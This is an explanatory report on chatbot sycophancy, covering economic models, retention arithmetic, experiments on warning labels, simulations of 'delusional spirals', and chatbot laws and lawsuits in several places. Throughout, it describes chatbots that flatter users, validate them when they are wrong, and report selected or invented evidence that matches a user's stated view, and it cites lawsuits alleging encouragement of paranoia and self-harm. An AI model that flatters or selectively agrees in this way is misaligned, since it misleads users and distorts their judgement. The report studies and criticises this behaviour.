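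The trend in Conlon and Schwardmann's data doesn't settle the matter. Companies advertise far more capable models now than in 2024. According to the theory, this should have increased sycophancy, but the models have also improved at the topics users ask about.

### Yes-men and slanted newspapers

Long before chatbots, the economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions when a firm bases their pay on the supervisor's judgement. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* illustrates the basic model with a boss who needs to estimate a number. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work hard to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. An employee who can guess that estimate will then shift their report towards it.

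A user who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up is often in the same position as the boss in Prendergast's model, with only their own opinion to judge the answer by. A chatbot company that trained on users' ratings would therefore have the same problem even if it had no rivals. Prendergast found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. A chatbot company could similarly train less on approval, but it would then learn less about what users find helpful.

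News companies resemble chatbot companies more closely, since both compete for customers who like to hear that they are right. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike blatant slanting. A newspaper then does best by reporting something between the facts and its readers' beliefs. If the two preferences are equally strong, and readers think unemployment is 8% when it is 6%, the newspaper will select facts that suggest 7%.

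When all readers share a belief, adding a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. When readers disagree, competition makes the slant worse, because rivals move apart to appeal to different readers and avoid competing as hard on price. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, two competing newspapers slant their news toward −1.5 and 1.5, positions more extreme than any reader's beliefs.

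Chatbots probably fit the case of shared beliefs better, because nearly everyone likes to think their ideas are good and their conduct reasonable. If so, competition should lower prices and leave sycophancy about the same, which is consistent with the lack of a trend since 2024.

Someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can find in each the facts that the other left out. Chatbot users lack this protection because chatbots slant their answers toward whoever is asking, so a second chatbot may well repeat the bias of the first. A second chatbot did help Allan Brooks. He asked Gemini about his theory in neutral terms, and it put the chances that the theory was right near zero. Users who consult a second chatbot are therefore better off not revealing their own opinion.

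In a 2006 model, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that news sources can gain by conforming to readers' beliefs even if readers want only the truth. Cheng and Reshidi compare this model with their own. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A perfect source would answer yes 80% of the time, while an honest source that is right 70% of the time would answer yes 62% of the time. The weaker source therefore says no more often (38% of the time against 20%), so a sensible user who hears a "no" will think less of the source. A weak source can protect its reputation by answering yes more often than its evidence justifies.

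In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a similar concern for reputation leads to exaggeration because the user asks for a quantity rather than a yes or no. This suggests that chatbots face more pressure to conform on questions such as "Is this plan good?" than on questions such as "How much will it cost?". In both cases, a concern for reputation makes honesty less profitable.

Gentzkow and Shapiro later measured how often US newspapers used phrases typical of one party's politicians and compared this with political donations in the areas where the papers sold. Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006) quotes Shapiro's summary that newspapers seem to match their slant to their customers' demand. This is evidence that real companies adjust their content to what customers believe, though a newspaper can do so only for a whole region at a time.

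### What works against flattery

Flattery that users notice can damage a company's reputation. A backlash made OpenAI withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, but that version had praised plainly absurd ideas. Suspicion of a business motive seems to have less effect on its own. One of the ChatGPT users in Noshin and colleagues' study who suspected one compared the flattery to the features of social networks. People have complained about those features for years but still use the networks.

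Business customers should want accuracy, but they don't necessarily get it. Botas and colleagues also tested how models handle tasks that take a doubtful claim for granted, such as a manager's request for a staff memo explaining why a supplement prevents flu. They counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered. Every model deferred to the user more in these tasks than in conversation, and flagship models scored from 17 to 70. Even Claude Fable 5, which hardly deferred in conversation, scored 19.

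An employee probably finds a model helpful when it carries out instructions without arguing. If the instructions contain a mistake, the employer may discover it only later, when it can be hard to trace to the chatbot. Business demand therefore discourages sycophancy mainly where mistakes are discovered quickly, as in programming.

Legal liability adds a cost that depends on harm, however many users are satisfied. Few users come to serious harm, but one $1 million claim would cancel a year's revenue from more than 4,000 people paying $20 a month.

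Personality settings let a company serve people who want candour without losing those who want warmth. Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory of slanted news suggests a further advantage. In their theory, one owner of two newspapers would cater to different tastes but, unlike two competitors, would have no reason to slant either paper beyond the views of the most extreme readers. Similarly, a company offering several personalities may have no reason to make any of them more flattering than its most flattery-seeking users want, at least when considering only its own customers.

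However, settings protect revenue better than they protect users. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that settings are enough, because many people in their study chose sycophancy whatever personal topic they were discussing. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study also felt that customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent, which would discourage people from asking for candour.

### What one point of retention is worth

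The experiments measure small differences in what people like, but these can matter a great deal to a subscription business. In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $8 to serve, leaving $12. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscription lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 10 months and earns $120. The table, also with invented numbers, shows what happens if the company makes its chatbot more flattering.

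| Effect of the extra flattery | Profit per subscriber |
|---|---|
| None | $120 |
| Retention rises to 91% | $133 |
| Retention falls to 89% | $109 |
| Retention rises to 91%, but longer chats cost $1.50 more a month | $117 |
| Retention rises to 91%, but legal claims cost $20 per subscriber | $113 |
| Retention rises to 91% for the 55% who like the change and falls to 88% for the rest | $118 |

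A one-point gain in retention raises profit by 11%, or $133 million for every 10 million subscribers. But any one of the items in the last three rows of the table is enough to turn that gain into a loss. One $1 million claim for every 50,000 subscribers would be enough to produce the legal cost in the table.

If products already flatter users about as much as they want, a company could reduce the flattery slightly and lose almost no subscribers. Even a small saving in computing or legal costs would then make the reduction profitable. But if users of AI companions want more flattery than they get, the same reduction would cost the companies that make them money.

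These amounts are too small for the published experiments to detect. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about one later conversation, not a paid renewal, so their 1.5 points can't go into the table. A company would need about 13,500 subscribers for each version of its chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in monthly retention from 90% to 91%. A company with millions of subscribers could run that test and have an answer after one billing cycle. But legal claims might not arrive for years, so the results would include the extra renewals and leave out much of the cost.

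## Whether warnings protect users

If competition doesn't change how much chatbots flatter users, a simple remedy is to leave the chatbot as it is and warn users about the flattery. The idea comes from the persuasion knowledge model, in which people discount what they hear when they know someone is flattering them. A user who has asked a chatbot about a quarrel could respond to the warning by thinking less of the chatbot or by feeling less sure of being in the right. A warning might have one of these effects without the other.

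### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real dispute, such as having excluded someone, over eight rounds with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It had the same instruction as the supportive chatbot in the *Science* experiments, to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners, which stayed on screen throughout:

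- A plain AI label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A sycophancy warning told users that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- A longer warning added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, presumably because participants already knew they were talking to a machine. Both warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Trust in its integrity fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the sycophancy warning and 0.16 with the longer one (a standard deviation is the typical spread between individuals). Trust in its competence fell by 0.11 with either warning, as did its perceived objectivity. Willingness to use it again fell by 0.15 with the sycophancy warning and 0.11 with the longer one.

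But neither warning reliably made people feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. People who saw a warning also felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who saw no label. The researchers conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

### What the confidence intervals rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that a label has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The 95% confidence intervals help distinguish the two by showing the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. In this table, positive numbers mean that the label helped.

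| Label | Fall in feeling in the right (SD) | Rise in intention to repair (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI label | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Warning that also named harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if its whole interval lay below that figure. By this rule, the longer warning did not meaningfully increase the intention to repair. The other three results for the two warnings are inconclusive because their intervals extend to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20.

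In the live-chat experiment in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that people felt more in the right by about one point out of seven when the chatbot took their side than when it criticised them. The published intervals imply a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. On that basis, the best estimate is that the warnings undid about a seventh of the effect, and they could have undone at most about a third. Sycophancy reduced the intention to repair by only about 0.26 standard deviations, so the shorter warning could have undone as much as two-thirds of that effect.

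These proportions are rough because they combine two experiments, and the comparison chatbot in the *Science* study was harsh. They do show that a banner does not cancel the influence altogether. However, perception and influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. The fall in perceived objectivity (0.11) was statistically significant and the fall in participants' sense of being in the right (0.09) was not, but the two are nearly the same size.

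### Is this the leaflet effect again?

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that their result may resemble that of Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiments, in which people discounted a shop's flattery but their favourable reaction seemed to persist. In both cases, knowing about the flattery changed people's considered opinion of the flatterer but did not remove all of the flattery's effects.

But the leaflet's readers stayed fond of the shop, whereas the people who saw a warning became less willing to return to the chatbot. They did keep their opinion of their own conduct, and they gave it without a time limit, so it was a considered judgement. The study did not measure implicit attitudes, so it is only a hypothesis that the two effects share a mechanism. Researchers could test it by asking people to rate the chatbot in a hurry and then to choose between chatbots several days later.

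Warnings may also fail because they don't change what the replies say. A person can distrust the chatbot and still find its arguments convincing, as Rathje and colleagues' results for one-sided facts suggest. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and a warning banner doesn't supply that missing perspective.

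Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even people who reason well become more confident without getting closer to the truth if the evidence they receive depends on what they already suspect. Their experiment adapts a puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must discover the rule behind them. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and then sees only 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 will feel increasingly certain, even though the real rule could be any three rising numbers.

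### Labelling the source and cooling the tone

Telling people that advice comes from an AI can affect them if they might otherwise have thought it came from a person. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, an AI label did not reduce the influence of the replies compared with a human label, but it lowered the likelihood of returning by 0.67 points, the rated quality by 0.64 and trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09.

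A disclosure that a chatbot is an AI may still matter for companions that users could mistake for people, but ChatGPT users already know it is an AI.

The same team tested a machine-like style and found that it made no significant difference to people's feeling of being in the right or their intention to repair. A company therefore can't remove a sycophantic reply's influence by making it sound less friendly.

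Perceived objectivity may matter more. In the experiment on labels, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". Warnings that make an adviser seem less objective should therefore help a little. But the researchers didn't assign people to see the adviser as objective, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

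### A warning that worked

The best evidence in favour of warnings comes from politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some first read a short notice that language models can have their own motives, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. The notice reduced the change in views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37–60%). It did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

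The AI in these experiments argued against participants' opinions, or in a random direction if their opinions were near the middle. People can discount an opponent's arguments and keep their own opinion, but discounting agreement is less comfortable because it means doubting themselves. The results may therefore be weak evidence about flattery, even though the warning was based on the same theory of persuasion knowledge.

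Political subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence sycophantic AI causes in political discussions, according to Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. People may find it easier to use a warning against an AI that opposes them than against one that agrees with them.

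Part of the contrast may also be statistical. In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, on housing policy, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, that would be less than 0.1 standard deviations, about the same size as the uncertain drop in how strongly people felt they were in the right when they saw the banners. The housing experiment could detect such a small effect because it measured attitudes before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. The banner study measured feelings about the dispute only after the chat. Measuring them beforehand as well would be an easy improvement.

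More specific warnings may not help either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people think the danger applies to others. But when Orchinik and Rand told some participants in their second experiment exactly which position the AI would argue for, this reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general notice. That difference could easily be due to chance.

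### What a perfectly informed user can still get wrong

Real users may ignore a banner or misunderstand it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sycophancy could mislead someone who does neither. They simulated a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence. She wants to know whether a claim is true and starts with even odds. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

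1. The user states an opinion, more often the one she currently thinks likelier.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
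4. The user revises her belief, and the next round begins.

A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of whichever side a report supports. Twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones raise her confidence in a falsehood from 50% to over 99%. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. It almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens in half of conversations with one that is always sycophantic.

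Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. When the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot's report supports her 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful one can support her unless both pieces of evidence contradict her, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears true evidence for her mistake in 64% of such rounds.

The researchers then simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. She spiralled far less often than the uninformed user, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial one. More frequent sycophancy was less dangerous because she noticed it. She was most vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect than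 invention.

Chandra and colleagues' estimate that real models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time comes from SycEval. That benchmark also counts warranted corrections as sycophancy, so the true rate may well be lower, which would put it in the range where the informed user remains at risk.

Probability theory limits the remaining risk. A user who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot behaves can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. That is a large improvement on a rate of up to one in two, so the result is fairly encouraging for warnings, provided that they turn users into ideal reasoners. But the researchers point out that even a rate of one in a thousand would affect a million people among a billion users.

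The simulated informed user knows more than any warning banner conveys. The simulation also leaves out people's desire to be right about themselves. Allan Brooks eventually suspected that ChatGPT might be sycophantic, but he continued anyway. However, the simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, while Brooks could also ask Gemini.

### What a label costs the seller

A warning that doesn't protect a user's judgement could still make flattery less profitable if it makes people less willing to return. In the *Science* study's live chat, siding with the user raised the stated likelihood of returning by about 0.3 standard deviations. The two warnings lowered it by 0.15 and 0.11, so a company would still keep about half to two-thirds of the gain.

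In the last section's invented subscription example, extra flattery raised monthly retention from 90% to 91% and added $13 of profit per subscriber. If a label undid 40% of that increase, retention would be 90.6%, and the flattery would still add about $8 per subscriber.

The example assumes that renewals change in proportion to people's stated willingness to return, which no one has tested. Participants stated their willingness after one conversation, and regular users might stop noticing the banner after a week. The effect might also fade as people forget why they distrusted the chatbot, as seems to have happened in the coupon experiment. Companies that sell companionship may lose less than makers of assistants, because the warnings left people feeling just as cared for.

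Much would also depend on which products have to carry the warning. If every chatbot carries the same one, a company gains nothing by making its product more candid, because it still can't remove the label. A label required only for products above some measured level of sycophancy would reward improvement, but regulators would first need a benchmark that companies couldn't easily dispute. A company free to choose its own wording would have strong reason to prefer the plain AI label, which some disclosure laws also favour and which had no downside for the chatbot in the experiment.

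### Changing the user or changing the reply

Besides warnings, the main intervention aimed at users is self-affirmation. It weakened the effect of Chan and Sengupta's flattering leaflet, but repeating it throughout a long conversation would be impractical.

Other approaches change what the chatbot says. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues had models turn a user's statement into a question before answering it. "I am convinced that my sister owes me an apology" might become "Does my sister owe me an apology?" This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

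Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models became more sycophantic as users expressed more certainty, and more so when a belief was framed as "I believe" rather than "the user believes". The models were also more sycophantic about hobbies and social relationships than about medical or mental health topics. Users can address this weakness themselves by asking a question without revealing which answer they want. But the experiments measured the models' replies, so they don't establish that this improves users' judgement.

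A chatbot can also question the user. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues propose a style closer to an interview, in which the model helps people reason through a situation before validating anything, but they haven't tested it. The closest evidence is an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. According to the Korean site Prism Agenda, people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. They also enjoyed the conversation less than people who talked to the validating chatbot and were less keen to return. The ordinary chatbot had effects similar to those of the validating one.

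Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies left out the other person's view, an omission that a chatbot can address by presenting that view. The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study did something similar, and its users ended up more satisfied with their social lives than the sycophantic chatbot's users. However, the study didn't separate the effect of presenting the other person's view from the effect of not affirming the user, and it measured satisfaction, not whether anyone apologised. Balanced replies may not be enough, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

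| Approach | Tested on people using chatbots? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy warning | Yes | Less trust, no reliable change in judgement |
| Self-affirmation | No, on readers of a leaflet | Weaker effect of flattery |
| Turning statements into questions | No, on models' replies | Less sycophancy |
| Challenging the user | Yes | More thought, less wish to return |
| Giving several perspectives | Yes | More satisfaction with social life than with a sycophantic chatbot |

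Changing a chatbot's replies looks more promising than labelling them, but a company may lose some user approval by doing it. Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot changed participants' opinions no more often than the ordinary one, though it was more likely to reduce their confidence in those opinions. It also came across as less respectful than the others, even though the researchers had told it to be respectful and avoid needless harshness.

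## What laws and lawsuits ask of companies

Companies may not make their chatbots less flattering without outside pressure, because doing so may lose them some users' approval. In the United States, much of that pressure comes from the states. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Some of these laws require companies to inform users. Others restrict what chatbots do, require tests and audits, or let injured people sue. Two laws signed since September 2026, one in California and one in New York, explicitly mention flattery.

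### Notices and reminders

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, deals mainly with what companies tell users. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It leaves out bots used only for customer service, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. An operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available in California, has these duties:

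- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is not one.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor of this and suggest a break.
- It must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm.
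- It must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

It isn't clear whether an assistant such as ChatGPT is a companion chatbot under this definition. *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the California Legislature's floor analysis of an earlier draft, quotes trade groups that asked whether a model running a mock job interview would be meeting "a user's social needs". The final law kept that phrase. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum also expects uncertainty about general-purpose chatbots to continue.

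New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025, as CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, notes. It requires companies to tell users of every age that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

These notices resemble the plain AI label that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A break reminder might do more because it interrupts the conversation, but the experiment did not test one. Most users would also seldom see one. Character.AI's active users averaged two hours a day in total. Allan Brooks, at about 14 hours a day, could have seen four reminders daily, but California would not have required any for him because he is an adult.

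### The engagement rule California dropped

An earlier version of SB 243 addressed the commercial incentive much more directly. As of July 2025, the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have required regular independent audits with a public summary. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed three months later includes neither requirement.

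The floor analysis was written before the engagement rule was cut, so it can't explain the cut. The trade groups' objections it quotes concern the definition of a companion chatbot, the cost of notices and audits, and private lawsuits, not the engagement rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* lists TechNet and CCIA among the bill's opponents, but that doesn't show that lobbying removed the rule.

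The clause was drafted too broadly. A tutoring chatbot that offers another practice question encourages increased usage, and so does almost any improvement to a product. A narrower rule could target the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied, such as pressuring users who say goodbye. California adopted a similar rule for children a year later.

### New York bans flattery toward minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of design features that operators may not provide to users under 18. These include features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", though the law doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy".

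The law applies to assistants as well as companions, despite its title. It covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts customer service systems, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else, and systems that businesses use internally.

Some of the other bans also limit how a chatbot can please a teenager. The chatbot may not present anything as its own opinion, claim a personal relationship with the user, or use personal information the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier. The rule on engagement is weaker than the rule on flattery because it forbids outputs that optimise engagement only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. Keeping a teenager talking is therefore not a violation by itself.

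The bill was introduced in the New York State Senate in January as the *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) and changed considerably afterward.

| | As introduced | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and sycophancy | Banned if the chatbot put them above the user's safety | Banned |
| Calling itself "I" or "me" | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Who can sue | Injured people and the attorney general | The attorney general |
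| If a chatbot encouraged self-harm that followed | Courts would presume that it contributed, unless the company showed otherwise | No such presumption |

The final version therefore forbids more flattery than the original but gives fewer people the power to do anything about it.

A chatbot may flatter a New Yorker only if its operator has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor, so operators can't avoid the law by not asking. Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, an operator can't accept a user's word that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way of checking age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, calls the age check inconsistent with a law that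 protects only minors the operator knows about. The two conditions are compatible, but they require companies to check adults' ages in order to identify minors.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, about 104 times what a $20-a-month subscriber pays in a year. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it, and to give up any profit it made from a violation. Taking the profit addresses the incentive directly, but the state would have to show how much the company earned from flattery. No published study has measured this, though a company's own A/B tests might.

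### California restricts excessive praise

California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that allows children to use a companion chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to prevent several kinds of behaviour, including "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

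The same list covers other ways of turning a child's attachment into use or spending. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship

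The rule on purchases could affect apps that sell intimacy, such as Enjoy-AI Town, if children in California use them. The law also forbids companies from using personal information from children's chats to target advertisements at them.

Default settings limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, and turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit equals the average time Character.AI's active users spent on the app. The limit would reduce how many ads an ad-funded company can show to children, whereas a company funded by flat subscriptions might spend less on computing.

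An operator that doesn't want to determine users' ages can apply most of the child protections to everyone, so some adults may get a less flattering chatbot.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Signed, in force from January 1, 2027 | Signed, main duties from July 1, 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Most chatbots, with narrow exceptions | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
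| Rule for minors | No flattery or sycophancy | Reasonable measures against disproportionate praise |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Certain public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, and their parents |

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the following year. If the deletion takes effect then, those duties will end six months before the new protections start.

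Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Competition may be part of the reason, since the law also applies to OpenAI's rivals and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one.

### Proving that a compliment broke the law

Suppose a 15-year-old shows a chatbot a weak essay and it replies, "This is brilliant." New York's attorney general could present that reply as a violation. The company could answer that the law forbids "design features", and that a sentence produced by a trained model is not a feature anyone designed. This argument relies on the distinction between intending to flatter and selecting for flattery. If a court accepted it, companies could escape the ban whenever flattery had emerged from training. But the law applies to features that generate such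 outputs "at any point" in an interaction, which makes the argument harder to win.

A court would also have to decide what flattery means. If deserved praise can count, even "well done" after a correct answer might qualify. Courts will probably read the ban more narrowly, but Ye and colleagues' survey suggests that experts won't give them a precise boundary.

In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks of several of New York's categories "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA complained in its veto request that companies couldn't tell in advance whether they were complying. Its letter quotes the older wording about putting flattery above safety. Removing that condition meant companies no longer had to judge when flattery endangers a user, but it also made the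 ban much broader.

California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is easier to test because it allows a comparison. A regulator could open accounts as a 15-year-old and submit 100 weak essays and 100 strong ones. If the chatbot called 90 of the weak essays and 92 of the strong ones brilliant, its praise would have almost nothing to do with quality. If the figures were 10 and 70, its praise would mostly depend on the quality of the work. In the second case, the company would have a good defence in California but might still have to explain to New York why its chatbot called ten weak essays brilliant.

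This method works for essays and arithmetic, where people can roughly agree on quality. It is much less useful when a teenager asks whether a quarrel was a friend's fault. Even Cheng and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether a reply to such a question endorsed the user.

In California, the law requires companies to take reasonable measures, so a bad result alone would not prove a breach. The important evidence would come from inside the company and show whether it tested for flattery, what its staff reported and what managers did next. A prosecutor could use a record like OpenAI's from April 2025, when staff discussed sycophancy before a release, to argue that the measures were inadequate.

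New York's law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by reply, conversation or user. Suppose a chatbot wrongly flattered known minors in 1% of a million replies. If the court counted replies, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. If the 10,000 flattering replies went to 1,000 teenagers and the court counted users, it would be $25 million.

### What companies must test and report

From July 2027, SB 1119 will require a company to write a risk assessment before releasing or substantially modifying a companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the company's tests for harm to children, name the public benchmarks the company used, and justify relying on those alone. This requirement is similar to the safeguard that OpenAI lacked for the version called HH, though it covers only children.

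The assessment may still miss ordinary flattery. The law defines psychological harm as "severe and reasonably foreseeable", so a company could truthfully report none from a chatbot with effects as small as those in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study. Flattery is more likely to come up in the independent audits, which will check compliance with the whole law, including the rule on praise.

The public will learn little from these audits because, under the final law, the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause, and the report stays confidential. Earlier drafts, recorded by CalMatters (2026), required auditors to send their reports to the attorney general within 90 days and required the attorney general to publish an annual report on them. The Legislature also removed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk and a reference to punitive damages.

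SB 243 will also require annual reports from July 2027. The reports must describe procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and give the number of referrals to crisis services. They don't have to cover flattery, retention or time spent.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they profit from user engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. With these orders, it can obtain internal records that outside researchers can't, including records of A/B tests.

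### Manipulation rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025, for adults as well as children. To apply the ban to a flattering chatbot, a regulator would have to establish several things:

1. The chatbot uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
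3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Everyday flattery would probably not meet this test, because few regulators would call it significant harm if a chatbot made someone slightly less willing to apologise. A case like Brooks's looks stronger, but a company could still deny that it manipulated anyone "purposefully" if the flattery had come from training on user ratings.

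The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and held a public consultation on it in 2025. The act is meant to address addictive design and dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they did not intend. Such rules could suit companion apps better than the AI Act does, because they could apply before significant harm occurs.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published more direct draft rules for human-like AI services. They would bar providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A ban on design goals has the same weakness as the word "purposefully", since a company can select for engaging replies without writing down addiction as a goal. An inspector would learn more from the metrics a company uses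 to decide whether to release a new version.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. They also accuse it of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states call this a reckless pursuit of profit.

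*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's reply. The company says it has built protections for children and reminds people to take breaks during long use. It says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. It also wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

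The average is relevant but doesn't refute the states' claim about vulnerable users. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The harm in Williams and colleagues' simulations didn't show up in the averages either.

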